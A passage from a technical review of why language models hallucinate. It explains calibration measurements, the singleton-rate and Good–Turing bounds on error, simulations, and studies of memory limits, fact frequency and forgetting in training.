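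| Model | Accuracy, base / tuned | ECE from letters, base / tuned | ECE from stated percentages, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% / 69.1% | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% / 79.3% | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% / 73.0% | 0.04 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% / 83.2% | 0.04 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% / 58.1% | 0.06 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.71 |
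| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% / 74.5% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.68 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model and worse calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the tuned models without the chat format, which let them separate the effect of tuning from that of the format. Tuning raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added about 0.03. The last column shows that the same base models, whose letter probabilities were well calibrated, were poorly calibrated when they had to state their confidence as a number. Models also stated higher confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it.

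Researchers disagree about which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on sample answers were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on sample answers still minimises cross-entropy and preference training doesn't. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that models were overconfident on MMLU after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers used. The two findings may be compatible, because minimising cross-entropy favours calibration on text like the training text, and MMLU questions don't look much like the conversations in an instruction-tuning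 set. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that benchmarks that reward confident guessing also contribute to the problem.

Choosing a multiple-choice letter is very different from generating a whole text. A question with four options has three errors, so the threshold for δ is 1/3, and an average ECE of 0.06 keeps δ on these questions to roughly 0.12. Calibration is easiest to measure on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues' separate theorem for them has no δ, so it doesn't require calibration. When Kalai and Vempala reprinted the GPT-4 plots, they noted that the plots show calibration on a test, not the calibration of generated text that their result requires.

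Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on open questions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and two sets each of mathematics problems and factual questions. For each question they drew 50 answers from the model, used a program to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered with a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, but many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

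A model can be well calibrated in this test and still have a high error rate. If the largest group holds 10 of the 50 answers, at most 10 can be correct, so at least 80% are wrong. A calibrated base model spreads its answers this way on questions about facts it hasn't learned, much like the model that spreads its probability over 365 dates.

The same experiments support the idea that a model has to be able to predict its own answer in advance to be well calibrated. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would give. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

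### Whole texts

A low loss guarantees a small δ only for short texts. If K is the amount by which a model's loss per text exceeds the lowest possible loss, in natural-log units, then δ is at most √(K/2). With an excess of 0.01 per token, δ is at most about 0.22 for a statement of ten tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 2.2, which is uninformative because δ never exceeds 1. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a related worst-case limit for another measure of calibration, and that limit also loosens as texts get longer.

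That measure compares two averages of −log p̂(x). The average over the model's own output is its entropy H, and the average over human text is its loss L. They are equal in a model that matches p. The difference is closely related to δ. If Tᵤ is the set of texts with p̂(x) above e⁻ᵘ, then

H − L = ∫ [p(Tᵤ) − p̂(Tᵤ)] du, over all u from 0 to infinity

The right-hand side adds up the calibration gap, with its sign, over every possible threshold. The theorem uses only the threshold 1/|E|.

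Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this difference in base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy on the models' own text was much higher and kept rising. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found this rise in GPT-2 and an older type of network. On the average trend that Cao and colleagues fitted, making a model ten times as large shrinks the difference by only about 11% on prose, but by about half on code.

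So base models aren't well calibrated over long texts, which is a problem for the rescaling argument. The difference H − L is also a slope of the loss, for an adjustment that raises the probability of every text to the same power and then renormalises. A nonzero slope means a better model exists nearby. Training doesn't reach it, presumably because the adjustment requires a sum over all possible texts, which no model can compute token by token. Rescaling by s is similarly difficult when g is hard to predict.

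The direction of the gap matters for the lower bound, though. The proof subtracts δ only because a model might put more of its output in T than the training text does. High entropy indicates that, on balance, the model puts less there. If p̂(T) is smaller than p(T), the bound holds without subtracting δ, and the difference can be added to it, so a base model can't avoid errors through this kind of poor calibration. The measurements don't settle the sign of the gap at 1/|E|, because the integral could be positive overall while the integrand is negative there.

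Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning pushes the gap the other way by lowering entropy and raising the loss on human text. In the largest models, entropy ended up below the loss. These models concentrate their output on texts to which they assign high probability, which is the kind of miscalibration that weakens the bound. The strength of the effect varied between model families. The study measured only probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the more concentrated output contained fewer false statements.

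## Facts that appear only once in the training data

When the calibration gap is small, the lower bound on err depends mainly on err_iiv. For a birthday missing from the training data, every classifier has an expected misclassification rate of at least 1/2, so a model's error rate depends on how often it has to write about missing facts. Missing facts can't be counted directly, but the facts that appear exactly once in the data provide an estimate of how often this happens.

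### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next example drawn did not appear in the training sample. Suppose the sample consists of ten statements about birthdays. Three give Ana's birthday, two give Ben's, and there is one each for Carla, Dev, Eva, Femi and Goran. The missing mass is then the probability that an eleventh statement from the same source is about someone new.

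We can estimate the missing mass by hiding each of the ten statements in turn and looking for it among the other nine. Ana's and Ben's statements turn up again, but Carla's, Dev's, Eva's, Femi's and Goran's don't. The hidden statement is new in five cases out of ten, so the estimated missing mass is 5/10. In general, the Good–Turing estimate is the number of examples that occur exactly once, divided by the sample size. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on species frequencies, and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

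Hiding one of the ten statements leaves nine, so the estimate is for a slightly smaller sample. This makes it too high by at most 1/N on average, where N is the sample size, but the estimate from a single sample can be further off. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee from earlier work that, with 99% probability, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N) of the true missing mass. This margin is almost 2 for ten statements, which is useless for a probability, but 0.006 for a million. The guarantee holds for any distribution, so applying it doesn't require knowing how common each fact is.

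### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to language models by treating arbitrary facts as answers to questions. Question c has probability μ(c) in the training distribution and a set of candidate answers, such as the 365 dates for a birthday. Each question's correct answer is an independent, uniformly random draw from its candidates. When the question appears, the training text gives the correct answer with probability α_c and otherwise "I don't know". Both responses are valid, so the error set E_c contains the remaining candidates, which for a birthday are the 364 wrong dates.

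The singleton rate sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. Abstentions add to N but don't count as answers. Kalai and Vempala call the same ratio, without abstentions, the "monofact" estimate.

In the sample of ten statements, the singleton rate (sr) is 5/10. The share of distinct facts that occur once is higher, at 5/7 or 71%, because the sample covers only seven people. The best-known illustration of the theory blurs this difference. Kalai and colleagues write, using a hypothetical figure, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Taken literally, the condition is about distinct facts. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 birthdays, 200 of them once and 800 of them ten times each. Then 20% of the facts appear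 once, but N is 8,200 and sr is only 2.4%. The singleton rate cannot exceed the share of distinct facts that occur once, because every distinct fact takes up at least one example. The conclusion is also loose, because the theorem gives a lower bound on the share of a model's responses that are false, and common questions count for more than rare ones in that share.

The theorem is about people who aren't in the sample at all. Carla and the other four matter because a sample with many names that appear only once has probably missed many more. Carla's own birthday is in the data, so a model with enough memory can repeat it. The example also makes it sound as if a model gets wrong the facts it has seen once, as does the abstract of the Nature version, where Kalai and colleagues say that facts without repeated support, such as one-off details, "yield unavoidable errors".

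A fact can appear only once even in a corpus drawn from most of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers work hard to remove duplicates, and that meeting notes and ordinary posts contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They add that in data with a power-law distribution, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes.

That fraction is again a share of distinct entities, and it can stay the same while sr shrinks. Suppose the i-th most common fact has a probability proportional to 1/i². In any large sample, half of the distinct facts are singletons. A million examples contain about 1,380 distinct facts, of which 690 occur once, so sr is about 0.07%. With a hundred times as much data, sr falls to 0.007%. If the probabilities are instead proportional to 1/i^1.1, rare facts make up much more of the text, so a hundredfold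 increase in data lowers sr by only about a third. Whether larger corpora solve the problem of missing facts depends on how quickly the frequencies fall from common facts to rare ones.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala proved the first lower bound of this kind, in a preprint of 2023 that they presented at the computer science conference STOC in 2024. In their setting, each training document is true and states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. They also assume what they call regularity: given the training data, every statement not found there is equally likely to be true. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

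err ≥ sr − Mis − 3ρ/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / N)

Here ρ is the largest possible ratio of facts to plausible falsehoods. Mis measures miscalibration over the whole range of probabilities, whereas δ measures it at one threshold. To compute Mis, one sorts statements into bins by the probability the model gives them, spreads the training distribution's probability in each bin evenly over the statements there, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities and the model's.

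The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what, where and when might occur exactly once in the training data. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the meals it describes. Few titles of academic articles appear only once, because authors list them on their websites and several indexes repeat them. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models still do, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The theorem does not cover sums and other facts that follow rules.

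The term 3ρ/γ makes the theorem weak for birthdays. At 99% confidence it equals 300ρ. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the term is 0.82, which is higher than almost any singleton rate. Birthdays also break the regularity assumption, because once the corpus gives Ana's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly false, while any date is still possible for someone whose birthday it doesn't give. Kalai and Vempala have a version that lets some unseen statements be up to r times as likely as the average, but it multiplies the 0.82 by r. For lunches, the term is negligible because there are so many false combinations of food, place and day that ρ is close to zero.

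### The theorem with prompts and abstentions

The 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts adds questions as prompts and allows "I don't know" as a response. It applies to any training algorithm, and Kalai and colleagues show that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They also show that some algorithm produces a model with δ = 0 and, again with 99% probability,

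err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

So no lower limit much higher than sr can hold for every calibrated model. The table gives both limits for birthdays, with sr = 0.2, 364 wrong dates per question and δ = 0.

| Training examples N | Lower bound on err for any algorithm | Upper bound on err for the best-case algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −0.135 | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.180 | 0.201 |
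| 10 billion | 0.193 | 0.200 |

The lower bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, with fewer than about 330,000 examples. Much of the gap at one million examples comes from rounding in the proof, where Kalai and colleagues replace several small terms with one simple expression. Adding up the original terms gives a lower bound of about 0.167 instead of 0.077.

The proof extends the earlier argument about missing birthdays. If the answer to question c never appears in the training data, one can imagine that it is picked at random after training, so any classifier's expected miss rate and false-alarm rate on c add up to 1. Kalai and Vempala had already used this idea, drawing the training data first and the facts afterwards.

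Kalai and colleagues then sum over all the questions whose answers never appear in the training data. They weight each question c by μ(c) × α_c, the probability that a training example contains c and an answer to it. These weights sum to the missing mass, so the expected value of 2 × err_iiv is at least the missing mass.

An unusually lucky classifier could still do better than expected if a few unanswered questions had most of the weight, but this is very unlikely because a question that comes up often would almost certainly have been answered in the training data. For N = 1 million, all unanswered questions probably have weights below 0.00002. With so many small independent draws, good and bad luck nearly cancel. The last two steps of the proof replace the missing mass with sr, its Good–Turing estimate, and apply the link between classification and generation. That link subtracts the number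 of valid responses per question divided by the number of errors. Each question here has two valid responses, which gives the term 2/min|E_c|.

The upper bound comes from a simple algorithm, which Kalai and colleagues describe again in the supplement to the Nature version. It memorises every answer in the training data. When a question has no answer there, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a candidate at random. It therefore never errs on a singleton, only on questions with no answer in the data, where a guess is right once in 365 attempts. The algorithm would be hard to build because it requires the training distribution's abstention rate on those questions.

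Abstentions in the corpus can lower a model's error rate without making the answers it does give more reliable. Suppose we add ten examples with the response "I don't know" to the ten birthday statements. N doubles, so sr falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A calibrated model trained on this data would abstain about half of the time, which would halve its error rate, but about half of the dates it gave would still be wrong. The corpus also contains "I don't know" where its writers didn't know something, which may not be where the model's training data have gaps.

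### Simulations with controlled singleton rates

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related in bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and in small transformers. They used data whose frequencies they could set. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the published version.

The facts for the bigram models came from the film database IMDb. Each fact was a row of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts get very many copies and most get few. They drew 10,000 of the resulting rows at random as training data. They could vary the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing the shape of the distribution. Each model generated as many rows as it had trained on, and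 a row counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the full set of true rows.

The hallucination rate rose almost linearly, from about 0% when no facts were singletons to about 50% when all of them were. A perfectly calibrated model should have hallucinated close to 100% of the time when every fact was a singleton. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows the lower rate only because it also subtracts miscalibration, which Miao and Kearns found rose with the singleton rate. They warn that the slope varied with the type of model and the data, and they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

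The result fits the theory but isn't a clean test of it. After producing a director's name, a bigram model picks the genre without regard to the film, so it can combine parts of two true rows into a false one. This error comes from the model's simplicity and can occur even if all the facts are in the data. Changing the Pareto distribution also changes more than the singleton rate. With few singletons, the 10,000 rows contain fewer distinct films and repeat each one more often, so the model has fewer films to confuse and gets more training on each fact.

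Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models less calibrated. They chose some of the experiment's 5,000 training rows and counted each item pair in those rows one extra time. Repeating 312 rows, about 6% of the data, increased miscalibration. It also halved the hallucination rate in some settings, mostly those with a high singleton rate. When they repeated nearly all of the rows, the effect vanished, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

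To test transformers, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 fictional biographies with seven details each, such as birth date, college and employer. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2 on samples with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Models trained on samples with fewer singletons again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster. At a singleton rate of about 28%, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, and the hallucination rate of T5-Small fell by roughly 40%.

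In one setting that Miao and Kearns recommend, repeating training examples reduced hallucination by up to 38%, but it increased miscalibration by up to 17% and took 1.5 times as much computation. The theory predicts this kind of trade-off between hallucination and calibration. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition began, while the model trained without repetition kept improving. Miao and Kearns think that the repeated examples draw the model's output towards facts it has learned well, but they acknowledge that the model may then bring up those facts too often.

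It is doubtful that the 40% reduction would carry over to large models. Current chatbots resemble GPT-2, which reads text in one direction, more than T5, which has a separate component for reading its input. In both sizes of GPT-2, repetition late in training increased hallucination. Repetition early in training reduced it by only 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had little or no effect. All four models have fewer than a billion parameters, and Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on short artificial biographies instead of pretraining them on ordinary text. They also leave open whether repetition would harm arithmetic and other skills that depend on learning a rule. Theory supports the general direction of the trade-off, which should hold for larger models, but these experiments don't show how large the gain would be or when in training to repeat the examples.

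### Facts that hint at other facts

The theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that the answers to different questions are independent, but in practice they often aren't. For example, twins share a birthday, so a corpus that gives one twin's birthday and says that they are twins also implies the other's. A singleton rate that counts only explicit statements therefore overestimates how much information is missing.

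More often, the data rule out some answers but leave more than one possible. If they leave two equally likely candidates for every missing answer, a calibrated model errs on half of the missing questions, for a total error rate of about sr/2. The theorem gives no useful bound in this case, because with one wrong candidate per question the term 2/min|E_c| equals 2 and the lower bound is negative.

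The proof also relies on independence to make lucky and unlucky guesses average out. Suppose a club register lists each member's birthday as a number of days after a reference date, and the training data don't include that date but leave ten equally likely possibilities. A model that picks the right date gets every birthday right, and otherwise it gets them all wrong. The expected error rate is still high, but there is a 10% chance of no errors, so a high error rate can't be guaranteed with 99% probability.

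Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption permits some dependence, but it still excludes informed guesses about which unseen statements are true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that under this assumption a model could almost never make a scientific discovery, which they define as a true statement missing from the training data. Chemistry and biology make some unseen statements far more plausible than others, so the paper replaces regularity with a "frontier" of candidates, each of which is true with a probability between a and b given the training data. All other unseen statements remain arbitrary.

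Every draw from the frontier is then either a discovery or a hallucination, and the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b). If each candidate has a 10% chance of being true, a model produces one discovery for every nine hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove an upper limit for models that keep frontier candidates in separate bins from statements they have already seen:

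probability of a discovery ≤ b × (sr + calibration error + √(3 ln(3/γ) / N))

The singleton rate appears here because discoveries, like hallucinations, come out of the missing mass.

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on a database of materials. The models had to name a material's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that didn't reveal its composition. The training examples came from the database's November 2024 version, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The researchers built training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the examples appeared only once, and the number of correct new formulas rose steadily with that share. The same happened when the models proposed edits to DNA sequences.

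Hallucinations and discoveries rose together on unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training set, as the theory predicts. Training on the same examples three or five times removed this trend. Calibration error then grew with the singleton rate, while the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat. Uzunoglu and colleagues also addressed one of the doubts about Miao and Kearns's simulations, that fewer singletons also mean fewer distinct facts. They drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements each time and varied only how many combinations appeared once, and discoveries still increased.

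These experiments support the qualitative link between singletons and new output, but not the exact formula. A singleton here is a combination of elements that occurs once, so water and hydrogen peroxide would count as the same "fact". The training sets were built with a chosen share of singletons, not sampled at random from known materials, so their singleton rate doesn't estimate the missing mass of the database. The test also required an exact match with a recorded chemical formula, so a different material with the right properties counted as a failure.

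### Wordings, copies and users' questions

The 2025 theorem assumes one wording per fact. Computing the singleton rate by comparing strings would count "Ana was born on 3 July" and "Ana's birthday is 3 July" as two singletons, although they state the same fact, and so overestimate the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by grouping documents with the same meaning, but they admit that doing so may make calibration intractable to measure. Kalai and colleagues expect several wordings to cause even more hallucinations, though they don't prove it. One plausible reason is that a model may learn a fact in one wording and fail to produce it in another. Models can also miss facts that occur many times in the data, and the singleton rate can't account for those errors.

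Copies make the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass too low, because the estimate is valid only for independent draws. If 50 websites reprint the only article that mentions Carla's birthday, the birthday is no longer a singleton, but the reprints provide no information about anyone missing from the corpus. For the same reason, Miao and Kearns's repeated examples left the missing mass unchanged. Removing duplicates corrects for reprints, but if a filter also removes statements that different people wrote independently, every remaining fact is a singleton and the estimate rises to 1. Estimating the missing mass of a real corpus therefore requires knowing which repetitions are independent.

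The theorem also assumes that users ask each question as often as it occurs in the training data. Suppose missing facts account for 20% of the training distribution. A model that guesses at random on them will be wrong about half of the time if half of users' questions concern such facts, and about 5% of the time if only 5% do. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher where it fails. That is likely for users who ask a model about things that are hard to find elsewhere. But someone who asks mainly about famous people will see an error rate below the singleton rate, because facts like Einstein's birthday, the preprint's example, appear in the data many times.

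## Errors on matters the training data do cover

Models also get facts wrong that occur many times in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions. When about 10,000 training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, accuracy was above 55%, so the model still got up to 45% of these questions wrong.

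Facts missing from the training data and facts that a model fails to learn both count as misclassification in the lower bound on err. More text can supply missing facts, but it doesn't help a model that can't represent the answer or lacks the capacity to store it.

### Unsuitable models

Some types of model can't produce the right answers however much text they train on. Kalai and colleagues measure this with a quantity called opt(G). Take a type of model, such as all trigram models, and let θ stand for one setting of its parameters. Each θ, combined with a threshold t, gives a classifier that labels response r to prompt c valid if p̂_θ(r | c) > t. G is the family of all these classifiers, and opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any of them reaches on the Is-It-Valid problem:

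opt(G) = min Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], over all g in G

A trained model of this type can't have a lower err_iiv than opt(G), so

err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here V_c and E_c are the valid responses and the errors for prompt c. The ratio is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

The preprint gives an example with two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The possible responses are "her mind", which is correct for the first prompt, and "his mind", which is correct for the second. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, and both prompts end in "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability q in both cases. Its error rate is 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, which averages 1/2 for every q.

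The same result follows from opt(G). Any classifier in the family has to give "her mind" the same label after both prompts, so it is wrong about one of them. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(G) is 1/2. The general bound is useless here because, with one valid response per error, it equals 2 × 1/2 − 1 − δ, which is never positive. The preprint's separate theorem for multiple-choice questions gives the correct minimum of 1/2.

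More training text can't help a trigram model with this sentence, but a longer context can. The pronoun is eight words before the blank, so the model would have to predict each word from the previous eight. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² possible eight-word strings, almost none of which would appear in the training corpus. A model that keeps separate counts for each string would then make errors because it had too little data rather than too little context. Transformers avoid this problem because they don't need separate counts for every context.

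Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a less clear-cut case. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few tokens, so it can answer immediately only if it has learned each token's spelling from other text and can count the Ds without writing out any steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes intermediate steps before its answer, spells out the word, keeps a running count and reliably answers correctly. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 is a poor model for the task. They think the question may also be unlike most training text, but consider this less important because reasoning models succeed.

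This example doesn't establish that opt(G) is large for models like V3, because a model can also fail when training doesn't find parameters that would have worked. Intermediate steps also change the family G. The probability of an answer becomes an average over all the chains of steps that could lead to it, so a model that can't count letters in one step may be able to count them in ten.

### Limited memory

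Even a suitable model has only so many parameters in which to store facts. The theorem that Guo and Li published in February 2026 gives the memory that a program needs to recognise random facts in their closed world, where every unseen statement counts as false. The program gives each statement a score between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on false statements. In the limit where facts are a vanishing share of the statements, the memory needed per fact, in bits, is at least

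KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) × log₂[μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)], summed over all scores x

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero if facts and false statements receive each score equally often, and infinite if facts receive some score that false statements never receive. So with finite memory per fact, any score that facts receive also goes to some false statements.

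Under a logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is to accept every fact along with some falsehoods, rather than store only some of the facts. Suppose everyone has a random 13-digit identity number, which takes about 43 bits to store, and a program has ten bits per person. It could store the full numbers of 23% of the people and nothing about the others. Or it could use a fixed formula to compute a ten-bit fingerprint of each person's number, store the fingerprint, and accept any number that matches it. The fingerprint method accepts every true number and about one in 1,024 false numbers. If true and false statements have equal weight, its average loss is about 0.004 in natural-log units, compared with 0.53 for storing full numbers.

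Nearly 10 billion false identity numbers pass the fingerprint program's test for each person, so a model that picked one of the accepted numbers at random would almost always be wrong. Its err would be close to 1 although its err_iiv was only about 0.05%, and the lower bound would again be far below the true rate.

With four bits of memory per fact, Guo and Li's formula allows a false-alarm rate of 1/16 if the program accepts every fact, or about 1/1,000 if it rejects half of them. A rate of zero would take unlimited memory in the limit they study, unless the program rejected everything.

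Guo and Li tested the prediction on two-layer transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models learned to score them against other random strings. Some false strings received scores as high as the facts. The models' scores implied about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached. Giving facts more weight in the loss made the models accept many more false strings. Giving them little weight spread out the scores on both facts and false strings, unlike the sharp clusters in the theorem.

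A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, fine-tuned on 10,000 random numbers or real ISBNs. In twelve runs, the implied memory was 14–22% above the minimum, and the ISBN runs were no closer to the minimum than the random-number runs. In both sets of experiments, the models trained on labelled false statements, which pretraining doesn't supply. The results therefore support the account of how limited memory leads to confident errors, but they don't show how many of a base model's errors arise this way.

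How much knowledge a model can store depends on how often each fact recurs in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured a limit of about 2 bits per parameter on controlled sets of facts. By its estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that reaching this capacity requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that capacity drops to 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on the 2-bit figure and the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured.

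*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's capacity to memorize facts grows in proportion to its size, both on controlled data and on facts from Wikidata, a public database. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that storing all of Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. That is far more pessimistic than the comparison with Wikipedia, but the two estimates cover different facts and assume different amounts of repetition.

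### Frequency and forgetting

Many facts in an ordinary corpus recur far fewer than 100 times. Kandpal and colleagues measured how this affected the accuracy of 2022 models by searching 2.1 terabytes of training text for the names of people, places and other entities. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with 10,000. In a manual check of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may state the fact only three or four times.

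People who could consult background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This is good evidence that repetition itself improves recall.

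Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, from several intermediate stages and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either repeated word for word or paraphrased. After each insertion, the probability of the right answer jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

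On this account, a model learns a fact when new gains arrive faster than old ones fade. Repeating a fact word for word produced larger initial gains than paraphrasing it, but the model also forgot faster, and by the end of the experiment the gains were similar. Chang and colleagues suggest a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between occurrences of a fact. If the interval is longer, the model loses the whole gain each time and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This hypothesis is based on extending the fitted lines to the point where no gain remains. The threshold would also depend on how training is set up. With 128 sequences per training step instead of 2,048, the estimated amount of text that erased a gain was dozens of times smaller.

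Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked what a transformer with 44 million parameters learned from the start of training. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six details such as birthplace and employer, and tested it on each person's details in sentence forms that training hadn't used for that person. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its accuracy on individuals then stayed near zero for a long time while it developed the internal connections that link a name to the details that follow. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

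The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later worked better than any fixed mix. Chang and colleagues found faster forgetting after word-for-word repetition, but Zucchet and colleagues repeated people while varying the sentences about them, so the two results don't conflict.

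A small model trained only on biographies began to make confident mistakes about people outside its training data at the same time as it began to learn about those inside it. Earlier, while its learning had plateaued, it had predicted details according to how common they were, which is the best a model can do for someone it has no information about. Once it could recall individuals, it applied the same process to unfamiliar names, although with less confidence than for familiar ones. Training on a new set of people then erased much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. These results may not carry over in detail to large models.

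### Frequent associations that override the prompt

A model may have learned a fact and still not use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both scientists and a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a model might have to decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but text about relativity is mostly about Einstein.

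Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether they knew it. None of the models could search the web. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for little or no step-by-step reasoning and the second is for more.

| Model | Error rate | Error rate when both separate answers were right | Share of errors where both separate answers were right |
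|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 19.0% / 2.6% | 60.7% / 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 34.5% / 6.0% | 55.1% / 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% / 3.1% | 2.0% / 2.6% | 78.1% / 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 7.9% / 6.2% | 57.6% / 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, most errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, error rates fell to zero in six settings and to at most 3.4% in the others. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Hu and colleagues used a Gemini model to write the questions.

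Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often associations appear in the pretraining data. In their mathematical model, the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one if the association behind it is common enough. But the main result assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding fact. They call this a simplification and note that stronger evidence in the prompt could reverse the outcome.

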